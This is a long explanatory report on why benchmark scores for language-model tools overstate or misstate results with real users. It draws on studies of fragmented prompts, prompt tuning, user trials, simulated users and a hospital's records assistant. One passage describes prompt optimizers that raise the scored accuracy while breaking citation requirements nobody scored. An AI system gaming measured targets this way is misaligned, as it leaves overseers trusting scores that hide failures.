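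*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the closest match to the benefits office's open chat, a test of models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The average score was 73.7 for complete questions and 62.1 for questions in pieces. The comparison includes only conversations in which the software had found every document needed, so poor searching cannot explain the difference. The four smallest models lost 17 to 19 points, while the most robust kept over 90% of their original performance.

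Model builders may be able to close more of the gap. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), special training recovered between 75% and 100% of what models lost in conversation, while four methods that left the model unchanged recovered much less. A deployer that rents its model cannot do this training and has to measure the loss on that model. For an open chat, results on a central test of single, complete requests will therefore probably be better than results in use, by a few points with a strong model and by many more with a weak one.

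### What a polished test prompt does to the score

Test prompts also tend to be better than users' prompts because engineers tune them, repeatedly rewriting a prompt and keeping the version that scores best on sample cases. Software called a prompt optimizer can do this automatically. Tuning changes the score and can change which model appears to be best.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, compared five models on eight sets of tasks, three public and five from the business software company SAP. They ranked the models twice, first using the same untuned prompt for all of them, as public leaderboards do, and then using a prompt tuned separately for each model. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the same model in a pair is ahead both times, across all possible pairs. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1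 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The average tau was 0.23. With five models there are ten pairs, so a value near 0.2 means that about six pairs kept their order and four swapped. On a set of school maths problems, a small downloadable model overtook the model that had led with the shared prompt. The ranking hardly changed for one easy job, sorting requests to a digital assistant into three categories, where tau was 0.95.

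Sadjoli and colleagues tuned each prompt only once, so some of the change in the models' ranking may be due to chance, particularly where models scored close together. They did not name the models, which all date from 2024. None were of the newer kind that reasons at length before answering, whereas all of Ku's models were. It is therefore unclear how much tuning changes the ranking of current models.

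Sadjoli and colleagues recommend tuning the prompt for each model before choosing one. This is sound advice for a fixed-prompt tool, because the office will run the tuned prompt on every file. Users don't usually type tuned prompts into an open chat, so the model that does best with them may not do best with "gist of this pls". If engineers tune a prompt on the model they already use and then try it on the alternatives, the comparison probably favours the current model. Sadjoli and colleagues did not test moving a prompt from one model to another.

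Tuning a prompt on the cases used to test it can also inflate its score. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt scored 95.3% when the tuning process could learn from the test examples and 73.4% when it could not. This 22-point gap comes from one experiment and will vary, but caseworkers would not see the higher score in practice.

A tuned prompt may do well on what testers measure while failing at something they don't. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran three optimizers on questions where the prompt also required citations in a fixed format. The share of correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. Valid citations fell because the tuned prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and a limit on reply length then cut off between 14% and 47% of replies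 before any answer appeared. With a limit about five times higher, the cut-offs disappeared and the answers improved further. The benefits office would have the same problem if it tuned a summary prompt under one length limit and released the tool with a lower one.

### Users who learn

Users can also write better prompts than the testers did, because they know their own cases, see the output and revise their prompts.

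In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied the prompts people write for image generators. In December 2023 they gave each participant a photograph or design and asked for prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. They randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, and participants did not know which one they were using. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth won a bonus. The analysis covers 1,893 people and more than 18,000 prompts. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used software to score how similar they were to the target.

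People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much of the gain came from the model, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the full gain. The rest appeared only with prompts from people who had adapted to DALL-E 3 while using it. Those prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so the better instructions helped only on a model able to follow them.

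The gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The task also made learning unusually easy, because participants saw the target beside each attempt and could tell what was wrong. A caseworker who receives a summary of a 200-page file has no correct summary to compare it with. She may learn to ask for a better layout, but she is less likely to learn that the tool drops dates from scanned letters. MIT Sloan's *Study*, the business school's article on the experiment, reports that the researchers expect the pattern to extend to writing and coding. One of them, Eaman Jahani, adds that the findings apply to tasks with clear, measurable results. The experiment covered only images and one change of model.

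If the pattern does extend to office work, a deployer that tests a new model on last year's logged prompts could underestimate the improvement. In the image experiment, such a test would have captured about half of it. The old prompts would be a fair guide to the new model's output in the first week after the change, but a poor one by the sixth month.

Jahani and colleagues also tested whether the deployer could adapt prompts for the user. A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts, as OpenAI's service did by default. The rewriting often added details nobody had asked for, and it removed 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2. MIT Sloan's article describes this as performance 58% worse, which greatly overstates the loss, since the images were still closer to the target than those from DALL-E 2. GPT-4's additions were meant to improve pictures in general, but these users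 wanted one particular picture. An office that silently expands every short request into its standard summary format takes the same risk when a caseworker wants only a date.

### A different mix of requests

People differ in what they ask for and how they ask, and the mix changes over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a method they call LENS to measure these changes in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's creators offered free access to people who agreed to share their data, and recorded the time and rough location of each request. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening prompt and reply from 479,000 English-language conversations between April 2023 and May 2024.

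The researchers sorted the prompts by time, user and place. They divided the whole period into 12 equal blocks, put users into eight groups according to how early they started and how heavily they used the service, and chose nine locations, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They then paired sets of prompts, such as those from early light users with those from late heavy users, or those from Tokyo with those from California. This gave 192 pairs, of which 64 were between time blocks, 56 between user groups and 72 between places.

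To measure how far apart the sets in a pair were, they mainly used MAUVE, a score other researchers had designed for comparing machine-written text with human writing. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar content get similar lists. The software then groups similar prompts and compares the share of each set that falls into each group. The score is close to 1 if the shares match and close to 0 if the sets hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection, which should differ only by chance, averaged 0.96.

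To measure the damage, Seegmiller and Preum took three fairly small downloadable models and trained a copy of each further on prompts and replies from each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. They tested each one on prompts from the other set in its pair, against a copy of the same starting model trained on prompts that matched. GPT-4o read both replies to each prompt and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table averages the results over the three starting models. The published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.

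| What differed between training prompts and new prompts | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Their headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the mean of the three loss rates. It is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. Suppose two versions of the benefits office's tool each summarise 100 files without error, and a judge prefers the layout of one version 73 times. The other version has a loss rate of 73% even though it made no errors.

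The average also combines rows that differ widely. With ties at 16%, two equally good models would each win about 42% of the comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% against a win rate of 37% is a mild disadvantage. It may be mild partly because the training sets for the time comparisons were cumulative, so a model trained on the first three blocks and one trained on the first six had seen many prompts of the same kind. The disadvantage still tended to grow as the gap in time lengthened.

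The results between user groups and between places are lopsided, and the shift score does not explain them. Prompts were more similar between user groups than between places or times, as measured by MAUVE, yet the loss rate for user groups was double the rate for time. Something other than the overall mix of topics must matter. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of prompts and found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. A model trained on a group's templates would have an advantage on more of them, which might account for part of the 87%. Language may explain some of the difference between places. The sample prompt they print from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English.

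Several features of the study limit what a deployer can conclude from the loss rates. The starting models had 7 to 14 billion parameters each, far fewer than the models that offices now rent. The judge was a language model, and it compared only 100 pairs of replies in each setting. The users had come for free access to a chatbot, and probably few of them were doing anything like casework.

Seegmiller and Preum's study differs from the benefits office's situation most in the question it addresses. They measured the shift between the prompts a model was trained on and the prompts it later received. The benefits office does not train a model. It rents a general one, already trained on a wide variety of text, and wants to know whether the prompts in its central test resemble the ones caseworkers send. If they don't, the tool works as well as before, but the test score is a less reliable measure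 of how well it works.

The shift measurements carry over better, because they describe users and do not depend on the 81 models. Over 13 months, prompts became longer and more exact about format, and early users and heavy users asked for different things from other users. A pilot usually recruits early and heavy users. The benefits office could calculate the same score for its test prompts and a sample of the caseworkers' log, then compare two random halves of the log to see what score to expect when there is no difference. A low score would show that the two sets differ. To learn which requests the test had missed, or whether the tool handles them badly, someone would still have to read the prompts and check the replies.

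## Do test results hold when people use the tool themselves?

The benefits office could read its log and check replies to find out how often the tool is wrong when caseworkers write the prompts. It would still not know what caseworkers do with the replies. A caseworker may overlook the correct date in a good summary or notice a mistake in a bad one, which also affects the decision on the claim. Researchers measure the combined result of people and model by giving the same tasks to a model alone, with a complete prompt, and to people who have to get help from that model in their own words. The model-only result is equivalent to a central test.

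### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, and for each one chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice.

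The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also pasted every full scenario into each model 60 times and asked it the same questions the participants answered.

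| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

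Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from 95% for the model alone to 69% in the conversations, and then to less than 35% in the participants' answers. The first drop was in the quality of the output, and it came from the prompts, because the models were the same. To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only 7 of those did the participant mention more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

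The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In another case, two participants described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar messages, and GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the one sent to emergency care had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. That detail may explain the different advice, which the researchers present as inconsistency.

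The second drop, from 69% to less than 35%, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In roughly half of these conversations, the participant's final answer did not include one. Participants were choosing from mostly wrong suggestions, since the models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were right. Participants' own lists were right 39% of the time, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A scoring rule that passes any reply containing the right condition overrates replies that also list wrong ones. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it passed a summary that gave three possible dates for a change of address, one of them correct.

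Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The tool scored 95% when tested alone, but it helped its users no more than a search engine would have.

The participants acted out scripted scenarios that covered only common conditions. Real patients might do better because they can feel their own symptoms, or worse because they are frightened. The trial is strong evidence that test scores and users' results can differ widely, but the size of the gap may be different for other tasks and users.

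If users always did 30 points worse than the test, a deployer could simply subtract 30 from the test score. The researchers therefore checked whether a standard exam could predict which scenarios would go badly. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The models outscored their users in 56 of 60 comparisons, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

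### Questions with one right answer

Medical self-assessment is hard to score, and vague answers might explain part of the gap. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by using 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test for language models. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The published collection contains 7,336 conversations, but the main analysis uses only the 650 participants in the final round of the study.

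The researchers tested the models alone in two ways. In the usual format, the model can reply only with the letter of an option, which makes scoring easy but leaves no room to work through a problem. Accuracy in this format differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. In the other format, the model received the question and the options with no further instructions and could answer at any length, as it would in a chat. This reduced the average difference to 10 points without requiring any users in the test.

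A 10-point difference was still large, and it varied from question to question. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. If users had simply received the model's own answers, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, below 1 only because of chance. Also using people's accuracy without help on each question to make the prediction raised the correlation to only between 0.55 and 0.63.

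GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B when the models worked alone. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the model and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues found that people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. People with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. An office that paid for a larger model because of its 25-point lead might see only a fraction of that lead in its staff's work.

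To find where the loss arose, the researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which a participant submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer but the participant did not use it. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in the remaining 43%. Most of these participants had asked a related question instead of copying the original, often leaving out a number that the problem needed.

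Most failures in this group therefore came from the reply, whereas in the medical trial more of the loss came after the tool had shown a relevant condition. This may be because users can copy the one answer to a multiple-choice question but have to choose from a list of possible illnesses. Summaries for caseworkers probably fall between the two, because it is easy to copy a date but not to judge whether a medical letter supports a claim.

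Only 34% of conversations went as the test assumes, with the user entering the question nearly word for word and submitting the model's answer. Using a model still helped more often than it hurt. Among participants who first answered on their own, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the model, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

Office work rarely involves multiple-choice questions, and the participants did not choose what to ask. These limits weaken the study's estimate of the gap a deployer should expect more than they weaken the comparison between test formats, which used identical questions.

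### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user, as Laban and colleagues did in the experiments on instructions sent in pieces. A simulated user would greatly help the benefits office if test results with it predicted results with caseworkers.

In the medical trial, test results did not hold when people used the tools themselves. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real participants did, and chose the right course of action in 57%. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, while real participants disagreed with each other. On scenarios where simulated patients chose the right action 10 points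 more often, real participants did so only 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results.

Simulated users based on newer models also made a tool look better than it did with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a public test in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop and a simulated customer asks for a refund or a new flight. The study replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played customers than with people.

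The transcripts suggest this is because simulated customers wrote differently from people. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Stronger models were not reliably better at imitating people. When the researchers told one simulator about these differences and asked it to behave more like a real customer, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index.

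The automatic check at the end of each task was another source of error. It passed a conversation if the database ended in the expected state. Participants rated 71% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partly successful. Participants could not see the database, so some of the disagreement may be their mistake, but a one-word verdict also does not distinguish a correct refusal from a botched request.

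Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, are more optimistic. They collected 909 conversations in which people used a model for maths tutoring or writing a document, and gave simulators a profile of each user's background and writing style. The simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. This need not conflict with the τ-bench results, because a rank correlation compares only order. A simulator can put assistants in nearly the right order and still score them all too high. That would be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for estimating how many errors staff will meet.

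Training a simulator on real conversations improves it. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the messages that participants wrote for 237 of their questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well different methods predicted people's accuracy on each of the new questions.

| Method | Correlation for GPT-4o users | Correlation for Llama 3.1 8B users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter-only answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
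| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user predicted results with real users less accurately than a test that gave the model the question and let it answer freely. Its main fault was that it did not make human mistakes. The trained simulated user gave the best prediction for both models, but for the weaker one the gain over the free-answer test was small (a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.61). A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained. The method also needs real conversations, which an office does not have before it releases a tool unless it runs a pilot.

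### The same prompt in different accounts

Users and testers can get different output from the same prompt, because many chat products store facts about the user or draw on earlier conversations. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US to paste 13 prepared prompts into their own accounts and copy the replies into a survey. They compared these replies with those from an "offline" test, which sent the same prompts directly to the same two models with no account attached.

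For all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the replies varied more across users' accounts than in the offline test. Tesla appeared in 93% of the offline replies to a request for company recommendations, but in only 35% of the replies from users' accounts. People with different tastes should get different suggestions, so this variation is not a loss of quality. Variation matters more on questions with a right answer. On one of two medical exam questions, the replies from accounts included all four options, some of which the offline test had never produced.

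Four questions with set answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers chose ones on which the offline replies already varied. For a broader test, they simulated ten users by adding invented profiles or other people's chat histories to 514 exam questions. Scores varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini consistently scored lower with the added profiles or histories than it did offline.

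Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalisation, but some may come from the system prompt and settings that a chat product adds to each request. Either way, if the benefits office's chat remembers earlier conversations, each caseworker's history becomes part of the prompt, and a test run from a fresh account does not cover it. The office could switch the memory off, which would increase its central control, or include accounts with a few weeks of history in the test.

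### Do better models still give better results?

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it matters which model an office picks, despite the narrow gap between users of the two models in *ChatBench*. In the study, 162 people in the US each used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. A page at the start described the model, but for two-thirds of the participants it named a stronger or weaker one than they were using.

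The finished work was better with stronger models, and the model's description made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that quality depended only on the model's true capability. The evidence supports their claim about descriptions better than it supports "only", because model strength accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in scores. The rest came from other sources, including participants' own skill and noise in the scoring. GPT-5 scored the work, and it agreed with human raters only weakly, about as weakly as the raters agreed with each other. Model strength made no clear difference on the picture task, where the same image generator produced every picture.

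The trial had no condition in which a model worked alone, so it can't show how much people improved or worsened the model's work. It does show that a stronger model can still produce better joint work when users write their own prompts. The medical trial gives a reason not to rely on small leads. Of its three models, Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when working alone and most often in conversation. However, the margins of error in conversation were about six points each way, so the order there could be due to chance.

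Morabito and colleagues also found that participants' opinions of the model they used varied with whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not with the quality of what they had made. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for checking the output. The same caution applies to the 82% of queries for which Home Office staff rated the information from Asylum Policy Search sufficient, though specialist staff may judge better than people recruited online.

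### Newer models

The models in the medical trial date from 2024. After the results came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that current models were significantly better at answering health questions, citing internal data, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). This may well be true, but it does not address the main problem. The three models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could add at most 5 points there. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask for missing symptoms and make clear which of its suggestions matters. Newer models may not do this reliably, since in Zhang and Coston's tests on prediction code, even models released in September 2026 often missed a purpose that the request did not spell out.

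*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with a model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. Doctors using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either of the later trials. The tool now helps these users, but testing the model alone still would not show how well they perform with it.

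People without training can also gain a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who had a model named the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, while those without one did so in 32.4%. Nearly all the students had used language models before, and they knew which medical details matter, whereas members of the public in the UK trial often did not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to several leading models beat beginners without them on seven of eight sets of biology questions. But the models alone often did better than the beginners who used them.

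The gap can be wider when the task involves more than answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory, where exploratory results suggested that the models helped beginners get further through the steps, even where they did not raise the share who finished. The researchers warn that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps with practical work.

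Researchers still test AI tools without users, and people still disagree about what those tests show. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reports on a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service. That is a fair objection to any test with prepared prompts, but it does not show that real users would fare better. In the UK trial, results were worse with real users than with prepared prompts.

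None of these trials included the models released in September 2026, so the size of the gap with the newest models is unknown. The trials of earlier models suggest that users now gain more than the UK participants did, especially if they know the subject, but that they often still get worse results with a model than it gets alone.

### Which result should the test predict?

The studies consistently suggest that testing a tool with complete prompts can't replace measuring results with users. In the two trials that tested the same model alone and with people, the gap between the two results varied with the question, so a deployer can't correct its test score by subtracting a fixed amount. The studies scored different things, so a deployer should compare its own figures only with those from studies that scored the same thing.

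| Study | Who wrote the prompts | What the researchers scored | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Participants | The model's suggestions and the participants' final answers | The model alone, simulated patients and people without a model |
| Chang and colleagues | Participants | Participants' final answers | The model alone, simulated users and people without a model |
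| Zhou and colleagues | Participants | Whether the agent completed the task | The same agent with simulated customers |
| Wang and colleagues | The researchers | The replies | The model without an account |
| Morabito and colleagues | Participants | The finished work | Other models |

The benefits office's 2% error rate in the central test and its 5% in real use are both rates of wrong replies. In the medical trial, the figure comparable to the 5% is the share of conversations in which the model named no relevant condition, which averaged 31%. A much larger share of participants gave a wrong final answer. The equivalent for the office would be the share of claims that caseworkers decide wrongly after using the tool, which the office has not measured.

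That share could be higher or lower than 5%. Caseworkers know the benefit rules and can open the file, so they may correct many of the tool's mistakes, as some *ChatBench* participants did with the weaker model. But caseworkers may also overlook a correct fact in a long summary. To find out, the office would have to compare decisions made with and without the tool on similar claims, as the Home Office did with its asylum summaries.

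## How can a tool be tested when its users' prompts are not known in advance?

The benefits office has to decide whether an open chat is good enough to release before it has a log of caseworkers' prompts to sample. Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, had this problem with ChatEHR, its medical-records assistant. Stanford tested fixed prompts and an open chat on the same platform, so its experience shows what a tester can learn about each kind of tool.

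ChatEHR puts a patient's electronic health record into the text that a language model receives. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its two modes. An automation runs a fixed prompt on fixed kinds of data, for example to identify patients who could move to a unit for less seriously ill people. In the chat, a clinician chooses which parts of a patient's record to load, and from what period, and then types any question. Automations make up 60% of the platform's use and the chat 40%, according to *ChatEHR*, the Shah Lab's page about the project.

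### Testing the fixed prompts

For each automation, the team builds a truth set, which lists patients, the part of each record that the model receives, the prompt, and the answer that clinicians settled on. The team reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or retires a model, and uses the scores to decide whether to switch. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records. If the new extract differs from the old one, the hospital's data have changed, and the automation may go wrong even though the model and prompt are the same.

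Central testing of this kind can stop a bad prompt before anyone depends on it. In 2024 the team piloted two automations. One summarized a patient's history before a first visit to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and about two-thirds of its summaries were usable. The other summarized a nurse's shift from data such as measurements and medications. The team wrote its prompt by listing what an ideal note would contain for a patient with acute chest pain. Six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm, and only one draft in eight was usable. The seven automations that Stanford later put into routine use do not include a nursing summary. Both pilots were small (the clinic's covered 29 patients and three physicians), but one in eight is so low that the sample size doesn't matter much. The testers could get a clear answer because they had the exact prompt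 and the kind of data it would run on.

Even a fixed prompt is harder to check once it is running. One automation screens 600 charts to find between 10 and 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of its suggestions, and the team adds their verdicts to the truth set. But clinicians judge the patients the automation suggests, so their verdicts do not reveal the eligible patients it missed. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the other charts. If a sample of 300 contained no eligible patients, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the other charts could still be misses, or about six patients for every 600 charts.

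### Testing the chat before release

Shah and colleagues concluded that no benchmark or set of benchmarks could anticipate everything clinicians would ask in the chat, but they still tested parts of it. To choose the system prompt, they ran three versions on five questions about each of ten patients, and one physician scored the 150 replies. This sample was enough to pick a version but far too small to estimate an error rate.

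The larger test used clinicians' own prompts. Stanford had run a separate secure chat tool since January 2024, and staff had to paste records into it by hand. The team expected summaries to be a leading request, based on use of that tool, published research and user surveys. It therefore decided to measure their quality before release. The ChatEHR chat pilot began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to about 150. Their conversations in July 2025 included 447 replies to requests for a summary.

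Software scored each summary by cutting it into short passages, searching the patient's record for up to 200 passages with similar content, and having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether the record supported every clinical fact. A claim counted as a hallucination if nothing in the record supported it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. On 9 September 2025 Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians. The team then applied the same method to a 10% sample of conversations up to 1 December.

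| | Pilot, July 2025 | After release, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 1,137 | 1,649 |
| Replies in those conversations | 1,796 | 2,387 |
| Summaries scored | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

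For this one task, the pilot predicted well what a larger group of users would get. The number of unsupported claims per summary fell by only 6%. Chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one in the last row, from 44% to 50%, in about one of every twenty comparisons.

Two features of the comparison probably helped the pilot predict results after release. The same software scored both samples, so if it was too strict or too lenient, it shifted both figures in the same direction. The users after release also resembled the pilot users, because both groups were early adopters. Only 1,075 of the 7,000 eligible clinicians had completed the required training video and become routine users when Shah and colleagues wrote. The pilot may be a poorer guide to results for the remaining clinicians. Stanford is also a single hospital system with an unusually large research staff, so its results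 may not hold elsewhere.

A steady rate can also be high. Clinicians received 23,633 replies in those twelve weeks. If 30% of them were summaries, as in the sample, those summaries contained more than 16,000 unsupported claims. A check at another hospital system, described below, suggests that the software may have counted too many. But the software compared only what a summary stated with the record, so it did not count omissions of important facts, which the benefits office treats as failures.

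The estimate covers about 30% of the chat's replies. The other 70% included answers to questions such as whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy. For these replies, Stanford had users' ratings but no comparable count of errors, so by the coverage formula most of the overall error rate is unknown.

### What clinicians asked for

After release, the team could sort the logged prompts to see what else people wanted. GPT-4.1 first rewrote each prompt as a short standard phrase, so that a polite request for a discharge summary became "Generate discharge summaries". Another program grouped phrases with similar meanings into 1,000 clusters and merged those that were close together, leaving 849. The largest category was summaries, at 30.3% of prompts, followed by looking things up in the record, at 27.6%.

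The Good–Turing estimate of 849 depends on two settings the team chose, the starting number of clusters and the distance at which two clusters merged. The sorting was also imperfect. Two clinicians who checked 100 prompts agreed with 73.5% of the assigned medical tasks on average.

A separate step sorted the replies to determine which counted as summaries, and clinicians agreed with 69.5% of its labels. One worked example in its instructions labels a request for a discharge summary as "text classification", apparently by mistake, so some summaries may have been left out of the error count. The mistake would affect both samples, so the comparison between them still largely holds.

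Stanford could now check how well an existing benchmark matched real use. MedHELM is a catalogue of 121 medical tasks, validated by clinicians and accompanied by 37 benchmarks, and its early results had helped the team choose models for the platform. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks in the chat matched one in the catalogue, though strict matching probably lowered the count. GPT-4.1 was instructed to create a new label rather than force a match, and the existing labels included writing synopses of clinical documents but not summarising a patient's history, the most common task. A benchmark for writing synopses would still have given the team some evidence of how well a model summarised histories. Even so, the experts' list did not cover a good part of what users most often wanted.

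Clinicians could also mark each reply with a thumb up or down. About 5% of users did, and two-thirds of their marks were positive. Among the five most common tasks, approval ranged from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. The team can use these marks to decide which tasks to examine first, but not to measure the error rate, because users who respond may differ from those who don't, and a clinician who hasn't checked a summary can't mark it down for a false date. Half of the summaries sampled after release contained two or more unsupported claims.

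### Cases for each type of task

An office with no log of users' prompts has to begin with a list of the tasks it expects. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for the UK's Cross Government Testing Community, suggests that teams record how much of the list they have tested. One example is a team that has tested all the scenarios in its requirements and 85% of the unusual cases it identified. Both figures measure progress through the team's own list, so a team can reach 100% and still have tested only a small part of what users will ask.

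Under the framework, departments can adapt the methods but should test more rigorously where a mistake could do more harm. A tool that corrects typing errors, for example, gets lighter checks than one that diagnoses illness. The benefits office can apply the same idea within a single tool. It might write 100 test cases for letters that refuse a claim and ten for notes of team meetings, even if caseworkers ask for meeting notes more often.

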